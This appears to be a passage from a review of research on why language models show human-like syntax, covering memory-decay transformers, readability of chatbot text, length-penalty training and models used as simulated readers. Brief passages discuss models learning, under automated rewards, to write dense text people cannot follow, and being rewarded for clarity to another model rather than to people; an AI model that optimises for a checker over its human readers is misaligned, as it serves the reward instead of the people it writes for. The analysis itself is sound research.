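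They multiplied each attention weight by a retention value that depends on how many word pieces back the word is:

retention(d) = 1, if d < E

retention(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1) / (n − E)]^(1/(2.718α)), if d ≥ E

Here d is the distance, n is the length of the context window, E is the size of a buffer in which memory is perfect, and α sets the strength of the decay. In the main experiments, E was 10 word pieces and α was 2. With these values, retention falls to 35% a tenth of the way from the buffer to the end of the window, and to 12% halfway.

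The models needed the buffer. Without it, they predicted text slightly worse than models with perfect memory and made many spelling mistakes, presumably because they lost track of the earlier pieces of a word. Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after seeing these problems, but also because people remember the last few words almost perfectly.

The models had 13.7 million parameters. Ten pairs trained on 10 million words of BabyLM, and another ten pairs trained on 100 million. The two models in each pair had the same random starting point and saw the text in the same order. The table shows the average effect of fleeting memory.

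| Measure | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on grammatical minimal pairs | +1.04 points | +2.30 points |
| Fit to self-paced reading, Natural Stories | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to gaze durations, Dundee | −17 | −18 |

Fleeting memory also improved prediction of new text, lowering perplexity by about 2% with the larger training set. Perplexity varies by about the same amount between random starting points, so the pairing was necessary to detect the improvement. The grammatical gains came mainly from structures such as subject–verb agreement, where the relevant words are usually fairly close together. Fleeting memory did not improve accuracy on irregular word forms, which depend on vocabulary, but it did not significantly reduce accuracy on any type of structure.

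### Better grammar, worse fit

Thamma and Heilbron think the grammatical gains most likely arise because most useful words are nearby. A standard transformer has to learn this from data, whereas fleeting memory builds it in. They expect the advantage to shrink with the billions or trillions of words that large models train on. This is plausible, but in their experiment the advantage was larger with 100 million words of training text than with 10 million. Since the models saw the smaller text about 200 times and the larger one about 20 times, the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data.

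They also suggest that losing exact words pushes a model more strongly toward learning abstract structure. In a related 2025 experiment, Masato Mita and colleagues started with a severe memory limit and gradually relaxed it. According to Thamma and Heilbron, performance on grammatical tests improved mainly late in training, after the limit had weakened considerably. It is therefore hard to tell whether the improvement came from the limit or from relaxing it.

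The worse fit to reading times is harder to explain. It cannot come from training on far more text than a person reads, because these models were trained on human-sized amounts. The fit worsened mostly for rare words, as it does in large models, but Thamma and Heilbron found no sign that the same underestimate of reading times was the cause.

ALiBi, also a recency bias, improved the prediction of text, but it improved the fit to reading times too, including those for Natural Stories. Thamma and Heilbron attribute the disagreement partly to ALiBi's separate, trainable decay rates. But Clark and colleagues used fixed rates in their experiment, and one rate shared by all heads also improved the fit, though by less. The studies differ in the shape of the decay and in the amount and kind of training text, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

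These interventions may not be memory limits in the human sense. In lossy-context surprisal, a forgotten word is gone, but a transformer trained with decay can learn to compensate. If retention is 12%, raising the word's attention score by about 2.1 restores its weight relative to words in the buffer, because e^2.1 is about 8, or roughly 1/0.12. One layer can also copy information to a nearer word, where the next layer can retrieve it. Fleeting memory and ALiBi would then be closer to a locality bias, which makes distant words harder to use but not unavailable.

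This would explain why such a bias can help a model learn without making it forget as people do, but not why the fit to reading times became worse. The result weakens the assumption that a more human-like design will produce more human-like predictions. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* objects that altering the parameters produces a different model. This objection applies especially well here, because a limit during training changes everything the model learns.

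### Where added limits succeed and fail

Adding a memory limit to a model works best where perfect memory is clearly the problem. Thamma and Heilbron describe a 2023 experiment in which memory decay made GPT-2's predictions for repeated passages more human-like. A limit also works well for the nested clauses that Hahn and colleagues studied, because their model specifies which words the reader forgets and what the reader wrongly expects as a result.

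Memory limits have helped less in other tests. In a 2024 study, Kuribayashi and colleagues found only weak evidence that memory-limited networks favour the word orders that are common across languages. Timkey and colleagues reported in 2026 that models with limited memory were no better at predicting how much people reread difficult sentences.

A better model of forgetting may not be enough to explain how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. When Timkey, Dillon and Linzen made their network discard the correct structure altogether, the slowdown it predicted was still far too small.

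Researchers have tried only a few kinds of memory limit. Oh and Linzen note that most existing methods make words fade from memory according to distance or frequency alone. They suggest making whole phrases fade, restricting retrieval so that similar items interfere with each other, and returning to recurrent networks, which have to compress what they have read. Training on less text might also limit short-term memory, because transformers learn to copy earlier passages only after considerable training.

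## Does knowing the origin of these patterns help predict new behaviour?

Developers keep changing how they train language models and what they use them for, so a theory about the origin of human-like patterns is most useful if it predicts what a model will do under new conditions. The three hypotheses lead to the same predictions about a model's ordinary English, but to different predictions about what happens when the training goal changes, the training text contains a different mix of sentences, or a model is used in place of a human reader.

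A model with an inherited memory limit or a locality bias should keep dependencies short even if its training goal changes. If the model has only learned to match the distribution of human text, its wording could drift in whatever direction the new goal favours.

The mix of training text should matter most if a model is matching the distribution of that text. If a processing limit stops it from connecting distant words, extra practice with such connections should help only a little.

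A language model used to simulate a reader should have difficulty where people do if it has human memory limits, whereas one that only matches text should have difficulty only where the text makes the next word improbable.

### Hard-to-read text from newer models

Many people complain that chatbots' writing has become harder to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark and colleagues tested this with text they collected from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were large, recent models (four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5), and five were small open models (two versions of Llama and three of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo).

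Twelve of the models held ten casual conversations each, the nine large ones looked for bugs in five pieces of software, and all 14 wrote 70 school essays. The researchers then counted features that psychologists associate with difficult reading.

Some content is hard to put simply, so counting a difficult feature in a model's text doesn't show whether an easier wording was available. To check, a program translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps the meaning roughly the same but changes the wording. If the feature becomes rarer after translation, an easier wording was available and the model did not use it. The table shows the general pattern for the large models.

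| Feature | Example | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | *reader-patience budget* | Rarer in all three settings |
| Nouns used as verbs | *calendar it* | Mostly rarer |
| Inanimate subjects with verbs for people or animals | *this asymmetry bites* | Mostly rarer |
| Object relatives without *that* | *the job you hate* | Mostly rarer |
| Object relatives with *that* or *which* | *the job that you hate* | Mostly more common |
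| Three or more nouns in a row | *horror movie soundtrack generator* | Mostly rarer in chat and coding, but little change in essays |
| Long dependencies | *the guitar sitting in the corner … teaches* | Mostly shorter in chat and coding, but unchanged or slightly longer in essays |

Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of these features might become rarer in any text. But the rare word sequences changed little or not at all in text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model, so the method alone doesn't produce the whole pattern.

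Only some features could be compared with human text. In essays, all nine large models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than students did in 2,934 highly rated essays. In conversation, most of the models also produced longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without *that* than are found in film and television subtitles. This comparison is weaker than the one with student essays because subtitles are a poor match for a chatbot's advice on buying a dog or moving to a new city.

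Dependency length is the feature most relevant to memory, but the results for it are among the least consistent. Clark and colleagues compared sentences of similar length and excluded those of more than 30 words, so their study left out the longest dependencies. They also tested only English, and the same models might behave differently in a verb-final language, where short dependencies require a different order of phrases.

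### Before and after post-training

The three Olmo models, each with seven billion parameters, help separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining. The base model was trained only to predict text, another was further trained to follow instructions, and the third was further trained to reason before answering. The difference between the original text and the round-trip version was smallest in the base model, larger in the instruction-following model, and largest in the reasoning model, where it was as large as in the much bigger commercial models.

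So a model doesn't have to be large to write this way, and next-word training doesn't seem to be the main cause. Distribution matching predicts this. But each stage of post-training changes both the examples and the rewards, so we can't tell from the comparison which change matters.

The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features across the three settings, and in eight of these the 95% intervals did not overlap. The comparison doesn't show what Anthropic changed, but it is evidence that models don't inevitably become harder to read as they improve.

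Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training in which a program rewards the model for correct answers to math or coding problems. The program can check an answer without reading the explanation. If the model also has limited space to work in, it benefits from packing more information into fewer words, whether or not a person could follow them.

### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues tested part of this idea on a small version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, which had already learned to follow instructions. They gave it structured descriptions of events to turn into sentences. Every event had two natural wordings, and in most cases one was a word piece shorter:

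- *gave his wife a gift* or *gave a gift to his wife*
- *the book the professor wrote* or *the book that the professor wrote*
- *knew the answer was wrong* or *knew that the answer was wrong*

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. A sentence earned one point if it was correct and properly formatted, minus a penalty for each word piece:

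reward = correct − λ × length

λ is the size of the penalty. In half of the runs, the model also lost reward for moving away from its original probabilities. This second penalty is known as regularisation, and β is its strength.

We can work out how these two penalties should combine. With unlimited training, the best balance between a short and a long wording would be:

log [p(short) / p(long)] = log [p₀(short) / p₀(long)] + λ × saving / β

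p₀ is the original model's probability, the logarithms are natural, and the saving is the number of word pieces that the short version leaves out. With the strongest penalty in the experiment, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, so a saving of one piece adds 2.5 to the right-hand side and multiplies the odds of the short version by about 12. A model that originally used both versions equally often would then use the short one 92% of the time. With the weakest penalty, λ = 0.01, it would do so 56% of the time. Without regularisation there is no such balance, and the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

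The results followed this pattern. With regularisation, the short versions gradually became more common as the penalty increased. Without it, any length penalty made the model drop *that* in over 98% of its correct sentences of the two trained types. People drop *that* in some contexts but tend to include it when the following words are hard to predict, which may help the listener.

The runs with neither penalty are better evidence about where the original preference came from. In those runs, both wordings earned the same reward, and the final share of short versions ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random starting point. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model's choices unstable, and the length penalty, when applied, determined their direction. If a processing limit had forced the model's original choices, they should have stayed similar from run to run.

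### How far the new habit spread

The model also started dropping *that* in constructions outside its training, such as *sure (that) the door was locked* and *so (that) we could follow along*. It was much less consistent with unrelated choices:

| Choice | Word pieces saved | Did the short version become more common? |
|---|---|---|
| *the old house's roof* or *the roof of the old house* | 1 | Only without regularisation |
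| *all the cookies* or *all of the cookies* | 1 | No, but the original model already preferred it |
| *to catch the train* or *in order to catch the train* | 2 | No |
| *a falling branch hit it* or *it was hit by a falling branch* | Usually 2 | No |

If the model had learned to prefer brevity in general, the last two choices should have changed, since they offered the largest reductions in length. It seems to have learned something closer to a tendency to omit *that*. None of the three hypotheses predicts how far such a tendency will spread. If we know that a preference came from text, we can infer that a new reward may change it, but not which other constructions will change with it.

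The experiment doesn't explain the longer dependencies in the large models' conversations either. Dropping *that* from *the book that the professor wrote* brings *book* and *wrote* one word closer together, which makes the sentence easier by a simple count of distance, but the reader loses a useful signal that a clause is starting. A pressure for short text can therefore make language harder to read without making its dependencies longer.

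The training also included *picked up the book* and *picked the book up* as a control, because the two orders have the same number of word pieces. A version with long objects would test memory better. If the model kept putting *up* next to *picked* after long training with a reward that ignored the order, something other than the reward would have to be maintaining the preference.

### Measuring model-written news

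Earlier models did not write longer dependencies than people. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) had six base models continue *New York Times* articles from the headline and first three words. The articles appeared after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them.

In sentences of 21 to 30 words, the average dependency was 3.64 words long in the newspaper's text. It was 3.51 to 3.53 in text from Mistral and four sizes of Llama, and 3.62 in text from Falcon. The newspaper's dependencies were longer than those of Mistral and Llama in every sentence-length group except the shortest.

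These averages depend on what the sentences contain as well as on how their words are ordered. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues therefore also used a score, Ω, that compares each sentence with other orders of the same structure:

Ω = (D_random − D) / (D_random − D_min)

D is the sentence's total dependency length, D_random is the average total for random orders of its words, and D_min is the smallest possible total. A sentence scores 1 if no other order of its words has a smaller total, and random orders score 0 on average. *He read the book quickly* has a total of 7. Random orders of the same five words average 8, and the smallest possible total is 5, as in *the book read he quickly*. The score is therefore (8 − 7) / (8 − 5), or one third.

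The journalists' sentences scored noticeably higher than those from any of the models, whose scores were almost identical. The journalists used structures that required longer dependencies but arranged the words more efficiently.

This difference may be only weak evidence against distribution matching, even though the models had no post-training and a perfect match to human text would include its word order. The models had trained mostly on web pages, not on edited news. The researchers also generated the text with settings that avoid improbable words and discourage repetition, so it was not a fair sample of what the models had learned. In addition, the human sentences tended to be longer. Earlier work found that the gap between real and random orders grows with sentence length, so pooling sentences of all lengths could raise the human scores.

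The result is still a reason to be careful about using average dependency length to judge whether a model has human-like limits. A writer's dependencies can be short because the words are well ordered or because the sentences are simple.

### Would people read the new text more slowly?

Predicted reading times come closer to measuring reading than counts of difficult features do. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles and compared predicted reading times for the two versions. They made the predictions with a version of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, which they had trained on eye-tracking data from people reading newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopaedia-style texts.

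| Average | Human article | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted time for the whole article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites were shorter, but their predicted reading time per word was higher, and it tended to rise most for the articles that the model shortened most. This fits the idea that compression makes text denser. However, the increase is only 3.5 milliseconds per word, while the predictor was off by an average of about 15 milliseconds per word on unfamiliar texts. Random errors mostly cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error on model-written text would not, and the predictor was trained only on data from people reading human writing. The evidence so far includes no measurements of people reading the rewrites.

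Cekini and colleagues also calculated surprisal with a small OPT model. The rewrites had about 6.5% lower surprisal than the originals, even though they used rarer words. Clark and colleagues found the opposite when they measured predictability from only the previous two words. Both results can be true, because an unusual phrase may be improbable given only the previous two words but fairly predictable from the whole context. Language models may also predict each other's style well. In either case, low surprisal under a language model is poor evidence that people will find model-written text easy to read.

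### Changing the mix of training sentences

Experiments that train models on filtered text, such as those on the order of phrases after *gave*, have shown that a model's preferences depend on its training text. The mix of sentences in that text can also determine which of two rules a model learns when its examples fit both.

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *does*, to the front. For *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*, two rules give the same question. One moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They give different results for *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*:

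- Moving the first auxiliary gives *Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?*
- Moving the main auxiliary gives *Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?*

The rule that moves the main auxiliary is hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses are nested, while the other rule is linear because it depends only on word order.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules. They also trained the models to copy statements, and varied which statements they used. Some had a centre-embedded clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing", while others had the clause at the end.

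None of the 50 training runs learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no centre-embedded statements, but most runs strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded. The models had never seen a question that required the rule, so they must have carried over something they learned from copying statements. Qin and colleagues suggest that counting back a few words is an inefficient way to find a verb's subject when clauses of different lengths can come between them, so the model does better by representing the clauses.

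A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. In *My zebra behind the peacocks smiled*, a model has to change *smiled* to *smiles*, which agrees with *zebra*, not *smile*, which agrees with the nearer *peacocks*. When 5% of the training sentences had centre embeddings, most runs did worse than chance on sentences like this one because they made the verb agree with the nearest noun. As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned to make it agree with the subject.

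Both errors seem to come from a lack of training examples that count against the simpler rule, which matters for the locality hypothesis. The same network that made verbs agree with the nearest noun used the distant noun correctly after different training, so its error may not reflect trouble reaching distant words. In the question task, the simpler rule doesn't favour nearby words.

Memory limits could still affect models indirectly through the text. If people avoid a structure because it is hard, models see fewer examples of it and may learn a simpler rule. This is unlikely to stop a large model from learning the rule discussed here, since English has many sentences with a single clause after the subject, though doubly nested sentences are much rarer. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that the number of examples a model needs also depends on its size. The researchers inserted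 examples of a chosen task into the pretraining data of Olmo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, controlling how often the examples appeared. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not.

### When the mix does not settle the rule

Knowing the mix of text is more useful for predicting the range of likely outcomes than for predicting what one model will do. When Qin and colleagues combined the two kinds of statement, some runs learned the hierarchical rule, some learned the linear one, and others switched between them throughout training. All of the models handled ordinary test questions perfectly, so a developer who checked only those questions could not tell that the models had learned different rules.

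Results also depended on how many different sentence structures the centre-embedded statements had. With fewer than 5, models learned the right answers for those structures but could not generalise to others. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

The experiments used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and networks with four or six layers, so the thresholds will not apply to a chatbot. The advice to test a model on sentences where competing rules disagree may carry over, as may the advice to train more than one copy before concluding that a particular kind of text causes a particular behaviour.

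### Embers of autoregression

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. Autoregression here means predicting each word from the ones before it. They use a model's training task, training text and architecture to predict what habits it will have, then look for those habits in tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text.

One of its predictions is that a model will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. Bayes' rule shows why:

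p(answer | question) ∝ p(question | answer) × p(answer)

Suppose the question is a message in code. Only one answer fits the code exactly, so it should not matter how ordinary that answer sounds. But a model that applies the code imperfectly might give the right answer 0.9 for the first term and a wrong one 0.01. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as probable as the right one as English text, multiplying the two terms gives it a relative score of 10 against 0.9, and the model will rank the wrong answer higher.

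GPT-4 made errors of this kind. When it had to decode *Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning* by shifting each letter 12 places, it answered *Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet*. It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common in internet text.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and somewhat better when the input was probable. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

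| Task | What varied | Accuracy when more probable | Accuracy when less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a message | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Put a message into code | The input | 21% | 11% |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as computational-level analysis, which explains a system by the problem it has to solve rather than the steps it takes to solve it. The method can therefore predict where a model will fail without showing whether the failure comes from attention, memory or something else.

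For syntax, the *Embers* method predicts that a model's errors will depend more on how rare or implausible a sentence is than on how far apart its linked words are. Some earlier results fit this. Claude did worse on deeply nested sentences when the events were implausible, and giving Chinchilla a couple of examples greatly improved its handling of nested agreement. A stronger test would compare common structures with long dependencies to rare structures with short ones. A memory limit would cause more errors on the long dependencies, while the *Embers* method predicts more on the rare structures.

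### What reasoning training changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. They expected that training for reasoning would help, but that the effects of next-word training would remain.

Both predictions were right. The new model did much better than earlier ones on rare versions of tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

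The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, partly because the model did so well on both. It returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. Tasks with similar accuracy also differed in how much hidden reasoning the model used. It was nearly perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters.

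Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which had no such reasoning stage. It correctly encoded or decoded 82% of ordinary English texts with a shift of three letters, a common choice online, but only 40% with a shift of six and 34% with nine. With random strings of letters, it scored between 16% and 20% whatever the shift. Musawi and Lu think the model had memorised coded versions of common words. That could explain why it did better on English, but so could a general preference for probable answers. Random strings may also be harder because a model splits them into more pieces.

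These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably solve such simple codes almost perfectly. If so, accuracy would no longer reveal the effect, and researchers would have to use harder tasks or measure the amount of reasoning. A new training goal doesn't necessarily erase what an earlier one produced. This matters for human-like syntax because the wording of today's models may combine habits from human text with habits from later rewards. The mix would depend on how long and how strongly each kind of training acted on the models.

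### Models as simulated readers

Developers sometimes use one model to simulate a person using another. This is cheaper and faster than recruiting people, but it works only if the simulated person has trouble where a real one would.

The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives the example of someone putting up a shelf with a chatbot's help. An instruction might not make clear whether to drill before or after finding the wooden stud in the wall. If another model were used to test the instruction, it might carry on without difficulty, and the test would miss a problem that could leave a real user with holes in the wrong place.

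A language model used as a simulated reader can miss a sentence that people find hard. Suppose a manual contains the sentence *Once you have drilled the holes should be cleared of dust*. Many people will first read *the holes* as the object of *drilled*, then have to go back when they reach *should*. The model's surprisal may rise at *should*, but far too little to predict the rereading, so a program that flags only large rises could easily let the sentence through.

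An instruction can be ambiguous without containing a surprising word. In *Attach the bracket to the shelf with the long screws*, the screws could be for attaching the bracket or could already be in the shelf. Each word is easy to predict under both readings, so surprisal would not reveal the ambiguity.

Asking a model to follow the instructions tests understanding more directly, but a capable model may work out the intended meaning from context or general knowledge that the user lacks, and it can keep every earlier step available. GPT-5 had little trouble with doubly nested sentences, so a test that relies on it could badly underestimate how hard a complicated instruction is for users. But GPT-5 also made errors on garden-path sentences, so it would not understand everything.

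Clark and colleagues' study of model-written text also used a simulated reader, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the human user in the conversations. In the coding sessions, it was instructed to ask for explanations in plain terms, but it might not have detected replies that a person would find hard to follow. Real users who said they were lost might have received simpler replies afterwards, so the measurements may not reflect how the models write to a confused person.

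The same problem would be more serious in training. If developers rewarded a model for being clear to another model, it could learn to write text that people do not understand. Distribution matching gives a reason to expect this, because a reader without human limits would not reward the writer for respecting them. To prevent this, developers could include human readers, or train simulated readers on records of where people reread and what they misunderstand. Training GPT-2 on reading times worked much better for garden paths than for object relative clauses, so developers would need to test a simulated reader on each kind of difficulty.

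### Predictions and outcomes

The outcomes below are for the conditions that researchers have tested, mostly in English.

| Change | Inherited constraint | Distribution matching | Locality bias of the model's own | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward short sentences | Choices that depend on the limit stay stable | Choices move away from human use, less so with regularisation | Linked words stay close, but optional words may go | Choices moved as distribution matching predicts, but the test did not isolate long dependencies |
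| Add post-training for reasoning | The model still avoids long dependencies | Human-like wording weakens | Dependencies stay short | Rare wordings increased in Olmo; in large models, longer dependencies appeared in chat and coding but not in essays |
| Add centre-embedded sentences to the training text | Limited improvement | The model learns the rule that the new mix supports | Some preference for the nearest noun remains | Most small transformers learned the hierarchical rule, but mixed text gave unstable results |
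| Make the task rare or the answer improbable | No effect unless memory demands also rise | Accuracy falls | No effect unless useful words are further away | Accuracy fell in GPT-4; in o1-preview the effect of improbable answers remained, and that of rare tasks was weaker |
| Use a model as a reader | Confusion matches people's in place and size | Difficulty rises only as far as words become less predictable | Difficulty rises with distance, but need not match people's | Surprisal often rises in the right places, but far too little to predict rereading |
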